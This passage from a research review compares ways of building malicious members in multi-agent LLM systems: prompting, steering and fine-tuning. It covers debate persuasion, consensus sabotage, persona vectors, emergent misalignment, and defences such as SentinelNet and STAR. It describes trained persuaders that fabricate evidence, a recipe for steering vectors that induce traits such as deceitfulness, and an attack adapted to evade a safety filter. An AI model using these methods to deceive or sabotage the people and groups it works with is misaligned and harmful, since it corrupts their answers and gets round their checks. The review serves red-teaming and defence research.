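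### Choosing the best of several messages

An attacker can improve on a single prompted message without any training. In Best-of-N selection, the model writes N messages and a judge picks the one to send. In one variant, Amayuelas and colleagues had a second model pick the arguments. Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues also built an attacker of this type in *When collaboration fails*.

Ju and colleagues rebuilt both attackers with Qwen3-4B and let each choose among ten messages. Honest accuracy fell to 57.8% with the method of Amayuelas and colleagues and to 56.4% with that of Kraidia and colleagues. Both lowered accuracy more than the single prompted message did (61.0%), but far less than the trained attacker did (31.9%). Using the predictor to choose among eight messages lowered accuracy to 55.2%, but the 1.2-point difference from the method of Kraidia and colleagues is too small to matter.

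In theory, selection could do much more. Suppose each message has a 10% chance of changing a member's answer. If eight messages were independent attempts, and the attacker always recognised one that would work, its chance of success would be

1 − 0.9⁸ = 57%

The real gain from eight messages is about 6 points. Messages one model writes from the same prompt and question are probably much alike, so they are not independent attempts. The judge also makes mistakes. The predictor's ranking of messages has a correlation of 0.49 with the real members' responses, where 1 would be perfect. Selection is limited to messages the model already writes, whereas training changes what it writes.

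### Persuaders trained on one listener

Most work on persuasion uses a single listener, and in that setting a better prompt sometimes matters more than training. In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models argue for false claims, such as that a writer who worked in Munich had worked in Paris. (This is a different team from that of *Persuasion from Within*.) Each model played both persuader and listener. The researchers either let the persuader choose its tactic or named one of eleven psychological strategies in its prompt. They then trained the persuaders on pairs of successful and unsuccessful messages and repeated the test on 1,919 facts.

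| Model | No strategy named | Best strategy named | Trained, no strategy named | Trained, best strategy named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.0% | 41.6% | 30.2% | 43.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.4% | 55.3% | 40.8% | 55.5% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 68.1% | 76.1% | 69.6% | 76.9% |

Naming the best strategy in the prompt raised the success rate by 8 to 13 points. Training added at most about 2 points to that, and it made Qwen worse when the prompt named no strategy. Ju, Chen and colleagues describe the gains from training as significant, but each success rate has a standard error of about 1 point, so most of the differences between trained and untrained persuaders could be due to chance. A badly chosen strategy weakened the attack. Llama succeeded on 41.6% of facts when its prompt named scarcity and on 13.2% when it named information isolation. The best strategy differed between models, so an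 attacker would have to test several against the intended listener.

Other training methods had larger effects. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), reinforcement learning that rewarded only the outcome raised the average shift in a stubborn listener's belief from 0.49 to 0.86 with Qwen3-4B, the model Ju and colleagues used as their attacker. The persuader also fabricated more evidence in games based on the Old Bailey test set, rising from about one claim per game before training to more than six after 100 steps. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) reports that rewards based on the listener's changing beliefs work better than prompting or outcome-only training.

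A persuader that does well against one listener may not do well in a group. Han, Liu and You (2025), in *ToMAP*, trained a 3-billion-parameter persuader to anticipate objections and estimate how far the listener agrees with them. In their tests it outperformed the much larger GPT-4o by a relative 39.4%. Ju and colleagues tested it in their debate, along with their own version of the 2025 strategy-trained persuader and a third persuader, P-RL. Bozdag, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) had trained P-RL by reinforcement learning to talk a single listener out of correct answers. The table gives honest accuracy on MMLU-Pro when each attacker sends its first message, and when the predictor chooses among eight messages.

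| Attacker | First message | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted Qwen3-4B | 61.0% | 55.2% |
| Han and colleagues | 60.1% | – |
| Ju, Chen and colleagues | 53.5% | 49.4% |
| Bozdag and colleagues | 46.4% | 37.7% |
| Ju and colleagues | 31.9% | 25.4% |

The persuader from *ToMAP* did about as much damage as the prompted model, and less than either Best-of-N attacker. It runs on an older and slightly smaller model than the attackers built on Qwen3-4B, which may partly explain why it didn't do more. Training a model to persuade evidently doesn't guarantee that it will do more damage in a group than a prompted model.

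P-RL came closest to the group-trained attacker, though its results varied by subject. Bozdag and colleagues trained it on TruthfulQA. On 50 TruthfulQA questions it had not seen, its first messages lowered honest accuracy from 65.6% to 28.7%, close to the 25.6% under Ju and colleagues' group-trained attacker. On MedQA, which neither attacker was trained on, P-RL lowered accuracy to 56.0% and the group-trained attacker lowered it to 43.9%. Unfamiliar questions therefore seem to weaken P-RL more than having three listeners instead of one. MMLU-Pro covers many subjects, which may be why an attacker trained on it does well on other datasets. The TruthfulQA result is only a rough estimate, though, because it comes from 50 questions.

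P-RL can also reason privately before it writes, in which case it sends longer messages. This lowered honest accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 46.4% to 42.8%, the strongest result for any earlier attacker without the predictor.

Misleading arguments can do far more damage to a single listener than the prompted attacker did to the group. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 55.9% to 27.3% after three turns of misleading persuasion, averaged over seven techniques. A single listener hears only the persuader, while an honest member of a debate also reads answers from two other honest members, who often support the correct answer. The models also differ, so comparing this 29-point drop with the group's 8-point drop does not show how much the other honest members help.

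### When a prompt does no better than noise

Ju and colleagues also tested attackers in a consensus game, where the aim is agreement and no answer is right or wrong. Three honest members and one attacker start at random whole-number positions from 0 to 20. In each round, every member sees the others' positions and latest messages, then writes a short message and chooses a new position. The honest members succeed if all three reach the same position within ten rounds. The attacker's position doesn't count towards agreement, so it can do harm only by influencing the others.

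The prompted attacker tries to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative. For comparison, a random attacker picks a new position at random each round and sends a message in favour of it. The honest members agreed in 45.8% of games with no attacker, 32.4% with the prompted one and 30.4% with the random one. The prompted attacker lowered agreement by 13.4 points, but the random one did as much damage without a plan, so there is no evidence that the hostile goal or the model's choice of words contributed anything. A simple rule that always picks the end of the line further from the honest members lowered agreement even more, to 24.4%.

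Supervised fine-tuning also did no better than the prompt alone, with agreement at 32.5%. The training examples were earlier hostile moves, most of them chosen because the honest members ended up further apart afterwards. But members of this game often move apart for reasons unrelated to the attacker, so many of those moves may have looked effective by luck. Training on them would teach the model to sound like an attacker, but not which moves work.

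Reinforcement learning gives the attacker feedback on the outcome of the whole game, and it lowered agreement to 14.0%, 18.5 points below supervised fine-tuning. A version that learned only where to move, with another model writing the messages, lowered agreement to 23.2%. About half of the improvement over supervised fine-tuning therefore appears to come from better positions, and the rest from learning the messages and positions together. The split is approximate because the two versions use different learning algorithms.

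The prompt failed to beat random movement only in this group of honest members. Ju and colleagues moved the same attackers, without retraining, into groups running six other models. The table shows how often the honest members agreed.

| Honest members | No attacker | Random | Prompt | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45.8% | 30.4% | 32.4% | 32.5% | 14.0% |
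| Qwen2.5-14B | 96.8% | 63.9% | 49.8% | 56.3% | 52.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95.5% | 61.3% | 43.9% | 44.0% | 20.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.6% | 53.0% | 43.2% | 41.3% | 26.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 92.1% | 71.5% | 56.1% | 50.2% | 28.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 93.6% | 73.8% | 59.4% | 54.0% | 47.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 94.1% | 78.5% | 78.5% | 75.1% | 75.3% |

The prompt beat random movement in five of the six new groups, by 10 to 17 points, and tied with it against Gemma. Against Qwen2.5-14B it was slightly stronger than the attacker trained with reinforcement learning, although the difference is within the variation between runs. Averaged over the six groups, the prompt lowered agreement by 36.3 points, 73% of the trained attacker's 49.5. Against Qwen3.5-9B it lowered agreement by 13.4 points, only 42% of the trained attacker's 31.8. The trained attacker was trained only against an imitation of Qwen3.5-9B,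 while the prompt isn't fitted to any particular model.

One likely reason for the poor result against Qwen3.5-9B is that those members failed to agree in more than half of their games even without an attacker. Any erratic member may be enough to disrupt a group that barely coordinates. Groups that normally agree nine times out of ten can cope with more random movement, so a deliberate attacker has room to do better than an erratic member.

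Groups of four to eight honest members agreed 15 to 29 percentage points less often with the trained attacker than without it, even with up to 50 rounds. The attacker's position in the network mattered more than the number of rounds. In a group of six where each member could see only its neighbours, an attacker at the centre of a star network lowered agreement from 24.1% to 1.8%. It did no harm at the edge, where it was connected only to a stubborn honest member at the centre. These tests did not include a prompted attacker, so they do not show whether its effect would depend on position in the same way.

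### The same game with a stronger prompted attacker

In May 2026, three of the same researchers had reported a smaller advantage for training. In *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the same game with GPT-4o as both the honest members and the prompted attacker. They ran 50 games for each of the ten possible mixes of three honest members, each stubborn, suggestible or neutral. In the baseline, an extra neutral member replaced the attacker, so the group stayed the same size.

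The honest members agreed in 95% of games without an attacker, 86% with the prompted attacker and 83% with one trained by reinforcement learning. The prompted attacker therefore lowered agreement by 9 points, compared with 12 for the trained one. When the trained attacker had to guess the members' personalities from an initial game, they agreed in 84% of games. Sun and colleagues conclude that the trained attacker is more effective, but the gap between 86% and 83% over 500 games is only about one standard error, and each attacker did better in five of the ten mixes.

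Which attacker did better depended on the mix of members, so a test with only one mix could have favoured either. With three suggestible members, agreement was 72% under the prompted attacker and 82% under the trained one. With two stubborn members and one suggestible member, it was 92% under the prompted attacker and 70% under the trained one. Single results are uncertain with only 50 games per mix, but a gap of 22 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

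Two differences from the later study could explain why the gap was so small. The prompted attacker ran on GPT-4o instead of a 4-billion-parameter model, and the trained attacker could only choose a position, which the software inserted into a fixed message. But in the later study, a trained attacker that learned only positions still beat the prompt by 9.2 points against Qwen3.5-9B, so the positions-only design is unlikely to be the full explanation. This suggests that the stronger prompted model, the different honest members, or both helped narrow the gap.

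### Weak attackers and easy targets

The debate results probably understate what prompting can do, because Ju and colleagues prompted only a small model. A prompt works on any model that accepts instructions, including models too large for an attacker to train. Huang and colleagues found that stronger models made better attackers, but this isn't guaranteed, since GPT-4o did not follow its instructions in debate.

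The prompt could also be improved. Its preferred length for arguments is under 60 words, while the fully trained attacker's messages on MedQA averaged 118. Some of the trained attacker's advantage may come from having room for a false derivation, which a prompted attacker could also have if instructed to write longer messages.

The honest members are easier to persuade than they need to be. One is designed to be suggestible, and all of them must argue in one to three sentences, which leaves little room to check a calculation. Members that worked through each problem before replying might be less likely to accept that 1, 2, 3 and 4 add up to 12. This could weaken the trained attacker more than the prompted one, because the trained one learned to write false derivations.

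Each group also has only one attacker. If there were two, one could falsely claim that the group already agrees, and the other could support that claim. Prompted attackers might gain more from this than trained ones, which are already persuasive alone. Ju and colleagues leave coordinated attackers to future work.

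## What single-model studies say about the three routes

The group experiments do not settle which route is strongest. Researchers more often compare the routes in large tests on a model working alone.

*Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting and steering on the same 25 personas, which were based on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Some personas had one unusual trait, others combined several, four were dark characters such as a narcissist, and one was neutral. Prompting used a system prompt of about 50 words that listed the persona's adjectives. Steering added a vector for each trait at eight of the model's layers. Each model received about 380 harmful requests on subjects from malware to medicine, and a safety classifier judged the answers. The table shows the share of unsafe answers,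 averaged over the 24 non-neutral personas.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Persona prompt | Persona prompt with sample dialogues | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% | 17.3% | 5.9% | 61.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.7% | 31.6% | 2.8% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 2.8% | 25.2% | 22.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 4.3% | 28.9% | 23.0% | 3.5% |

Steering was far more dangerous on Llama, and prompting was more dangerous on the other three models. Li, Yang and colleagues conclude that a safety test using only one method can miss a model's main weakness.

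However, the steered Gemma and the larger steered Qwen were no less safe than the same models with a neutral prompt. The choice of persona also made little difference, with rates between 9.5% and 11.7% on Gemma and between 1.5% and 5.2% on the larger Qwen. The researchers take this as a sign that these models resist steering, but a vector too weak to have an effect would give the same result. They scaled every trait vector to length 1 and used α = 1.0 on all four models. Activations are larger in some models than in others, so the same vector can be large relative to one model's activations and negligible relative to another's.

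The sample dialogues were five harmless exchanges in which the persona talks about everyday matters. On Llama, they removed most of the persona prompt's effect. Similar dialogues with no persona gave 2.8% unsafe answers, slightly below the neutral prompt, so harmless examples seem to make safe answers more likely. An attacker who adds examples to a hostile prompt would need examples of the harmful behavior, like the invented conversation in *PsySafe*.

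### Controls for strength

On Llama, the researchers checked whether steering outperformed prompting only because it was the stronger intervention. They asked the model 50 everyday questions under each method, and another model rated the answers from −2 to 2 on each personality trait. Of five steering strengths, α = 1.0 produced ratings closest to those from prompting, with an average gap of 0.22. The researchers then compared the unsafe answers from prompting with those from steering at that strength.

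| Persona | Prompted | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Careless (low conscientiousness) | 41.4% | 29.5% |
| Cooperative (high conscientiousness and agreeableness) | 3.8% | 81.8% |
| Dark composite | 31.3% | 66.3% |
| Neutral | 3.3% | 3.8% |

Steering was therefore not more dangerous for every persona. The cooperative persona, which provides the study's most striking result, also had the worst match in strength, with a gap of 0.41. Still, a modest mismatch in personality seems unlikely to explain a rise from 3.8% to 81.8%.

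A second control varied the steering strength for five of the personas. On average in the full results, those five were unsafe 21% of the time with prompting. With steering, they were unsafe 11.3% of the time at α = 0.25, 33.8% at 0.5 and 70.2% at 2.0. So even on Llama, whether prompting or steering is more dangerous depends on the steering strength the experimenter chooses.

### A cooperative persona that becomes dangerous

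The cooperative persona, which is organised, thorough, kind and warm, was among the safest on Llama when used as a system prompt but the most dangerous of all when used as a steering vector. In one published example, the prompted model declines to help with plagiarism, while the steered model calls plagiarism vital to academic work and begins a numbered list of strategies.

Personas that were dangerous as prompts tended to be safer as vectors, but this pattern was weaker across the full set of personas. The rank correlation between the two methods was −0.90 for the five personas at low strength, where −1 would be a perfect reversal. For all 24 personas at α = 1.0 it was −0.37, which could be due to chance.

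Li, Yang and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They measured how closely each trait vector aligns with a direction in the model's activations that earlier research had linked to refusing requests. An alignment of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. To steer towards the low end of a trait, they reverse its vector, which also reverses the sign of the alignment. The next table shows the alignment on Llama and the unsafe answers for the ten single-trait personas.

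| Trait | Alignment of the high end with refusal | Unsafe, steered high | Unsafe, steered low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.09 | 81.0% | 40.7% |
| Conscientiousness | −0.16 | 77.2% | 29.5% |
| Extraversion | −0.03 | 48.0% | 62.5% |
| Agreeableness | −0.11 | 72.3% | 45.3% |
| Neuroticism | +0.08 | 8.7% | 62.5% |

For four of the five traits, steering away from refusal was more dangerous than steering towards it. The exception is extraversion, which is almost unrelated to refusal. But all ten vectors made Llama less safe, so the refusal direction isn't the whole explanation. If it were, steering towards low conscientiousness should have made Llama safer than normal, but it raised the unsafe rate from about 4% to 29.5%. Steering Llama's activations in almost any direction seems to weaken its refusals, and the direction determines by how much. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*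 (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which even random vectors made models comply with more harmful requests.

The cooperative persona was also the most dangerous steered persona on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model that reasons at length before answering. At α = 4.0 it gave unsafe answers 60.0% of the time, compared with 28.8% for the neutral persona. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model of the same size, averaged only 9.3% unsafe answers under steering and showed no such pattern. Both belong to the Qwen family, so a model's family is not enough to predict how it will respond to a steering vector.

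Prompts were more predictable. The ranking of personas by danger was similar across the four standard models, with correlations from 0.71 to 0.96, so an attacker could test a persona prompt on one model and expect it to work fairly well on another. Llama gave more unsafe answers with the careless persona than with the narcissist, the psychopath or the dark composite, so the most effective persona may not be an obviously malicious one.

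### Vectors made from prompts

The trait vectors in *Persona Non Grata* came from 200 pairs of contrasting sentences per trait. Another common recipe starts from system prompts. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced it in 2025 under the name persona vectors, and *Steering at the Source* (2026) describes their version, which uses five pairs of contrasting system prompts and 20 questions for each trait. The steps are:

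1. Write system prompts that call for the trait, such as deceitfulness, and others that call for its absence.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both kinds of prompt.
3. Discard the pairs in which the prompts did not work. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), a second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, and a pair stays only if the first answer scores at least 50 and the second scores below 50.
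4. Average the activations over the words of each answer, then subtract one group's average from the other's.

The experimenter still has to choose which layer to add the vector to. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses one about halfway through the model, because earlier work found the middle layers most effective.

Steering of this kind therefore depends on prompting. If a model refuses the hostile system prompt, the third step leaves few pairs to average. If it complies even mildly, the attacker can record the difference once, drop the prompt and multiply the vector by any α. That could push the trait further than the prompt did, but make the output less coherent.

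Persona vectors also let researchers observe fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Runjin Chen and colleagues found that training on narrow data shifts a model's persona broadly, and used that shift to explain why the model then misbehaves on other subjects. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that a negative α can suppress a trait introduced by fine-tuning. If these accounts are right, all three routes can move a model along the same direction, though not necessarily equally far or with the same side effects.

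The side effects of this recipe can be large. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) used it on Llama 3.1 8B for 50 behaviours and compared the vectors with short role prompts. For misaligned traits such as deception and power-seeking, a judge model scored how strongly the answers showed the trait, giving steered answers 71.3 out of 100 and prompted ones 69.4. Over all the behaviours, however, coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting, and relevance to the question fell to 44.0 from around 80. Those averages include every trial, and some may have used more steering than an attacker would.

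Steering and prompting nearly tied on misaligned traits overall, but the results varied by trait. Steering raised hallucination by over 60 points more than prompting did, but on Llama it was less effective than prompting at inducing psychopathy. Yang and colleagues steered their malicious member with a hallucination vector, so they may have picked a trait that suits steering unusually well.

### Ordinary concepts

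When the aim is to make a model talk about a given subject without losing the thread, prompting has a clear lead. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested all three routes on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, with two small Gemma 2 models. A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

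score = 3/(1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with c = 2, i = 2 and f = 1 scores 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A steered model that repeats the concept and ignores the question therefore scores zero.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 0.894 |
| Best fine-tuning method | 0.741 |
| Best steering method, with a trained vector | 0.543 |
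| Steering with a difference of averages | 0.239 |

The method in the last row uses the same subtraction as persona vectors. Wu and colleagues chose the best of 14 values of α for each concept, so a badly set α is unlikely to explain the low score. Prompting also gained the most from a bigger model. Its score rose from about 0.7 on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma to 1.07 on the 9-billion-parameter one, while simple steering stayed near 0.24.

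Later work has narrowed the gap between steering and fine-tuning. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected their vectors more carefully from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into separate features. Their steering performed nearly as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights and that scored 0.615 in the original test.

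These concepts are mostly harmless, and developers train models to follow harmless instructions. A hostile prompt has to overcome the model's safety training, which a vector may bypass, so prompting may not keep its lead when the behavior is hostile. The result matters more if the saboteur has to keep its text fluent and relevant.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior in areas the training data doesn't cover. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered by accident that models trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and have since produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and other narrow datasets.

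Li, Dai and colleagues trained four models of 27 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code. They compared these with the same models without that training, given either a system prompt telling them to be evil or eight examples of evil answers. A judge model scored how evil the replies to ordinary user questions were, from 0 to 100. The average score was 49.9 with the system prompt, 27.7 after the training and 17.5 with the examples.

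The system prompt's lead is weak evidence of the most that training could do, because the prompt explicitly called for evil while the training data contained only bad code. Training directly on harmful answers might well score higher. The format of the data also matters. When the researchers rewrote the same material in a different format, for instance turning medical advice into code, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average.

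Li, Dai and colleagues also measured, before training, how far each question's activations lay from the average of the training data. The further away a question was, the less evil the trained model's answer, with an average correlation of −0.75 across the four models. For the evil prompt, the average correlation was −0.08. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not simply the adoption of an evil persona.

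That second average is misleading because it combines −0.66 on Olmo with +0.69 on Gemma. On Olmo, prompting produced the same pattern as training. The researchers also grouped the questions before calculating the correlations, which usually makes a relationship look stronger than it is for single questions. The safer conclusion is that the trained models' misconduct reliably weakened on questions less like the training data, while the prompted models' misconduct had no pattern common to all four models. This fits the group experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which members fine-tuned for one subject generally did less damage in others.

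Other studies also find that the training data affect the result. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), training one Qwen model on six datasets produced different kinds of misaligned character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training may also reduce a model's ability to play distinct characters. If so, a model trained this way could be a poor saboteur in a group where it has to pass as an honest specialist.

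Steering can reproduce the effect without keeping the trained weights. Cao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, ran the trained and untrained versions on the same prompts, and averaged the differences between their activations. They then added the resulting vector to the untrained model's activations. The steered model gave coherent harmful answers in all 16 categories of request they tested. It did so more often than the trained model overall, though less often in several categories. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, steered well-behaved models with single features linked to bad characters and got misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

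Qwen3.5-27B is also the model that personality vectors left almost unchanged in *Persona Non Grata*, with 3.5% unsafe answers. The two studies used different requests and judges, but the contrast makes it unlikely that this model resists steering in general. A better vector or a larger α probably explains the difference. However, Cao and colleagues found that harmful answers became rarer again at high steering strengths, as the text became incoherent.

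### From one model to a group

No route is strongest in all of these studies, and the routes' ranking varies with the model, the vector and the behavior measured. How much of this applies to a multi-model system depends on how the system combines its models.

With plain routing, the solo results carry over almost directly, because the earlier routing formula works for unsafe answers as well as wrong ones. The estimates here assume six copies of one model, each answering an equal share of queries, and use the neutral prompt's unsafe rate for the honest members. On Llama, a prompted member would add (17.3 − 3.3)/6 = 2.3 percentage points to the system's unsafe rate, and a steered one would add (61.8 − 3.3)/6 = 9.8. On Gemma, the prompted member would add 3.5 points and the steered one almost nothing.

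In debate, the malicious member also has to influence the other models, and none of these studies measures that influence. The other models might be less likely to accept arguments from a member that sounds openly evil, though that member could still cast a wrong vote.

Complying with a harmful request is also different from working against a group. The steered cooperative persona on Llama was eager to help whoever asked, and no evidence suggests that it would get sums wrong or argue against a correct answer. The prompted member in Yang and colleagues' experiment was nearly the opposite, since it would have passed a test for unsafe answers but badly damaged the feedback system's performance on mathematics.

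## Whether defences stop a prompted attacker

A defence has to find the malicious model or limit the effect of its messages. Defence experiments therefore show how easy a prompted attacker is to detect and how much of its harm a system can undo. Several of these experiments test only prompted attackers, so they provide limited evidence about trained ones.

### Repairing the prompt

A defender who can read a hostile prompt can also remove it. Zhang and colleagues tested this defence on their GPT-3.5 team of a planner and an assistant, after putting the dark character in both the system prompts and the user's message.

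The simplest defence the researchers tested is a filter that blocks user messages that look dangerous. GPT-4, used as the filter, caught the attack on 95.0% of harmful tasks but only 16.7% of harmless ones. Llama Guard, a model built for such filtering, caught it on 49.2% of harmful tasks and 1.6% of harmless ones. Both kinds of task used the same character, so the filters seem to have reacted mainly to the harmful request. When the researchers adapted the attack to the GPT-4 filter, detection on harmful tasks fell to 6.2%.

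The "doctor" defence repairs the system prompts before the members start work:

1. Each member takes the dark-traits questionnaire.
2. If a member's score is too high, a doctor model reads the results and the member's system prompt, and writes a new prompt.
3. The member takes the test again, and the cycle repeats until the score falls below a threshold.

The "police" defence leaves the prompts alone and adds a member that criticises dangerous replies. The table shows both defences against the full attack.

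| Tasks | Measure | No defence | Police | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Process danger | 100.0% | 100.0% | 21.6% |
| Harmless | Joint danger, round 1 | 50.0% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| Harmless | Joint danger, round 3 | 45.0% | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Harmful | Process danger | 98.4% | 98.4% | 26.2% |
| Harmful | Joint danger, round 1 | 38.4% | 38.4% | 3.0% |
| Harmful | Joint danger, round 3 | 21.5% | 4.6% | 1.5% |

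The police agent can respond only after a member has written something dangerous. It therefore had little effect in the first round and could not lower process danger, which a single dangerous reply triggers. By the third round, however, it had cut joint danger by at least two-thirds.

The doctor did much better, but it did not fully restore the team. Without an attack, the same team gave dangerous replies on 2.0% of harmless tasks and 31.2% of harmful ones, measured on a larger set of tasks. With the doctor, the attacked team returned to roughly its normal rate on harmful tasks, but its rate on harmless tasks was still about ten times normal. One likely reason is that the doctor rewrites only system prompts, and the user's message still contained the character.

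The threshold of 20 reported by Zhang and colleagues is also puzzling, because untouched members score about 33 and treated ones still averaged 44.2 on harmless tasks. Either the threshold uses a different scale or the cycle stopped early. The researchers also measured only danger, so a doctor that deleted a member's job description along with the character would have scored just as well.

### Scoring each message

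When members belong to different owners, a defender may see only their messages. Feng and Pan (2025), in *SentinelNet*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to score messages in a debate. The training data came from debates under three simulated attacks, including the assigned-answer attack by Amayuelas and colleagues. Each example pairs a good response with a bad one, and training minimises

loss = −log σ(R_good − R_bad)

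where R is the model's score for a response and σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. If the good response scores 2 points higher, the loss is −log 0.88 = 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is −log 0.12 = 2.13. A further term of the same form compares the good response with a reference answer.

After every round of a debate, each protected member scores everyone's messages. It blacklists the k lowest scorers and ignores them from then on.

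Feng and Pan tested this with five honest members and three malicious ones. Against the assigned-answer attack, average accuracy across six datasets rose from 70% to 90% by the third round. The *PsySafe* attack, which was not in the training data, was harder to stop. Under that attack and two others new to the detector, accuracy settled at 83–88%, compared with 97–98% without an attack.

The abstract claims nearly 100% detection within two rounds, but the results section gives 85.9–92.1%, depending on the dataset. The detector flagged 8–13% of honest members and missed 9–14% of malicious ones. In a group of this size, that amounts to

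5 × 0.08 = 0.40 to 5 × 0.13 = 0.65

honest members wrongly excluded per debate, and 0.27 to 0.42 attackers still taking part. Feng and Pan give these rates by dataset, not by attack, so the rate for prompted attackers alone could be higher or lower.

The blacklist also excludes someone even when everyone is honest. In an honest group of eight with k = 1, each protected member would exclude someone in the first round. The detector was trained to separate right answers from wrong ones, so it would probably exclude the weakest honest member. That might improve the group's accuracy, but it would not show that the detector can detect malice.

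### Correcting individual sentences

Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification*, correct a suspicious member's messages and let it keep talking. Their method, STAR, has four steps:

1. A verifier model marks every sentence of a response as true or false, gives its confidence from 0 to 1, and writes a correction for each false sentence.
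2. The confidence values of the false sentences are summed to give a suspicion score.
3. If the score exceeds a threshold, the other members receive a corrected version of the response.
4. The final vote leaves out the suspicious members.

In one example, the question is why a heavy metal band needed electricity at the stadium. The correct option is "concert", and the attacker argues for "building". The verifier accepts the attacker's first two sentences but marks the third, which draws the wrong conclusion, as false. Its confidence is 0.40, so the attacker's suspicion score is 0.40. The score is the sum of the confidences for all sentences marked false, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. An honest response with four sentences wrongly marked false at 0.20 each would score 0.80, twice the attacker's score.

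Luo and colleagues tested groups of three honest members and two prompted attackers, who argued for a preset wrong answer. They ran three models (Qwen-Plus, GPT-5-Nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo) on 400 questions from each of three datasets (MMLU, CommonsenseQA and LogiQA), and compared STAR with four earlier defences. The Challenger and Inspector defence, from Huang and colleagues, has members question one another's messages and adds a reviewer. ARGUS also relies on review. BlindGuard and G-Safeguard analyse the network of messages and isolate suspicious members. The table shows averages across the nine combinations of dataset and model, with attackers working independently.

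| Defence | Accuracy | Tokens used, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 1.00 |
| Challenger and Inspector | 47.7% | 1.40 |
| ARGUS | 49.3% | 7.66 |
| BlindGuard | 55.9% | – |
| G-Safeguard | 56.5% | – |
| STAR, excluding votes only | 47.4% | – |
| STAR, correcting text only | 64.8% | – |
| STAR, complete | 70.0% | 2.03 |

Correcting the text raised accuracy by 29 points and excluding votes raised it by 12, which suggests that these attackers did more harm by persuading others than by voting. When the two attackers coordinated their arguments, accuracy was 30.3% without a defence and 69.6% with STAR, so coordinating barely helped them against STAR.

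However, the corrections also give the honest members information that the verifier judges to be true. A knowledgeable verifier could improve even a group with no attacker, and the main comparisons all include attackers, so some of the 34-point gain may come from better advice. STAR's detection rate, above 70% in every setting, counts only the malicious members caught and not the honest members wrongly flagged, so a detector that flagged everyone would score 100%.

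### Disabling the lowest scorer

Yang and colleagues have every member answer first. An outside supervisor scores the answers, and the system disables the lowest scorers before routing or discussion begins. The supervisor is either a reward model or an untouched Qwen2.5-7B acting as a judge. They also try defences without a supervisor, in which members vote out a suspect or the router can use its second choice.

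These defences reportedly recovered 95.31% of the initial performance on average. This figure is the defended score as a share of the honest score, not the share of the damage repaired. On CocoNot, for example, LLM Router scored 56.8% when honest and 36.8% when attacked by the member trained by reinforcement learning. The reward model defence raised the score to 54.1%, which is 95% of the honest score, but the attacked system kept 65% of the honest score even without a defence.

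When any score above the honest score is counted as 100%, the published results for attacked systems average 95.7% with defences, close to the published average, and 84% without them. The defences therefore repaired about (95.7 − 84)/(100 − 84) = 73% of the damage, which is still substantial.

Yang and colleagues tested the defences only on the steered member and the one trained by reinforcement learning, not on the prompted one. A judge would probably find the prompted member much harder to identify than the steered one, because the prompted member did nearly as well alone as the untouched model, while the steered member was almost always wrong. Even a judge that recognised every wrong answer would have little reason to single out the prompted member.

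Some of the measured recovery may also not come from removing the attacker. On HumanEval, the feedback system scored 64.3% with only honest members and 56.4% with the steered member. Adding the judge raised the score to 87.9%, far above the all-honest score. The judge may have removed weak honest members too, and might have improved the all-honest system just as much.

Safety was harder to restore. On CocoNot, the defended systems averaged 89.2% of the honest score. The feedback system with the reinforcement-trained member scored 25.4% without a defence and about 23% with either supervisor, so the defence did not help it.

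### Defences that change the baseline

Ju and colleagues tested defences with and without an attacker in their consensus game, where three honest members try to meet at one position on a line. They adapted three filters from research on groups that must agree although some members are faulty:

- The numerical filter (W-MSR) sorts the other members by position and hides the highest and the lowest, so an honest member sees only the one in the middle.
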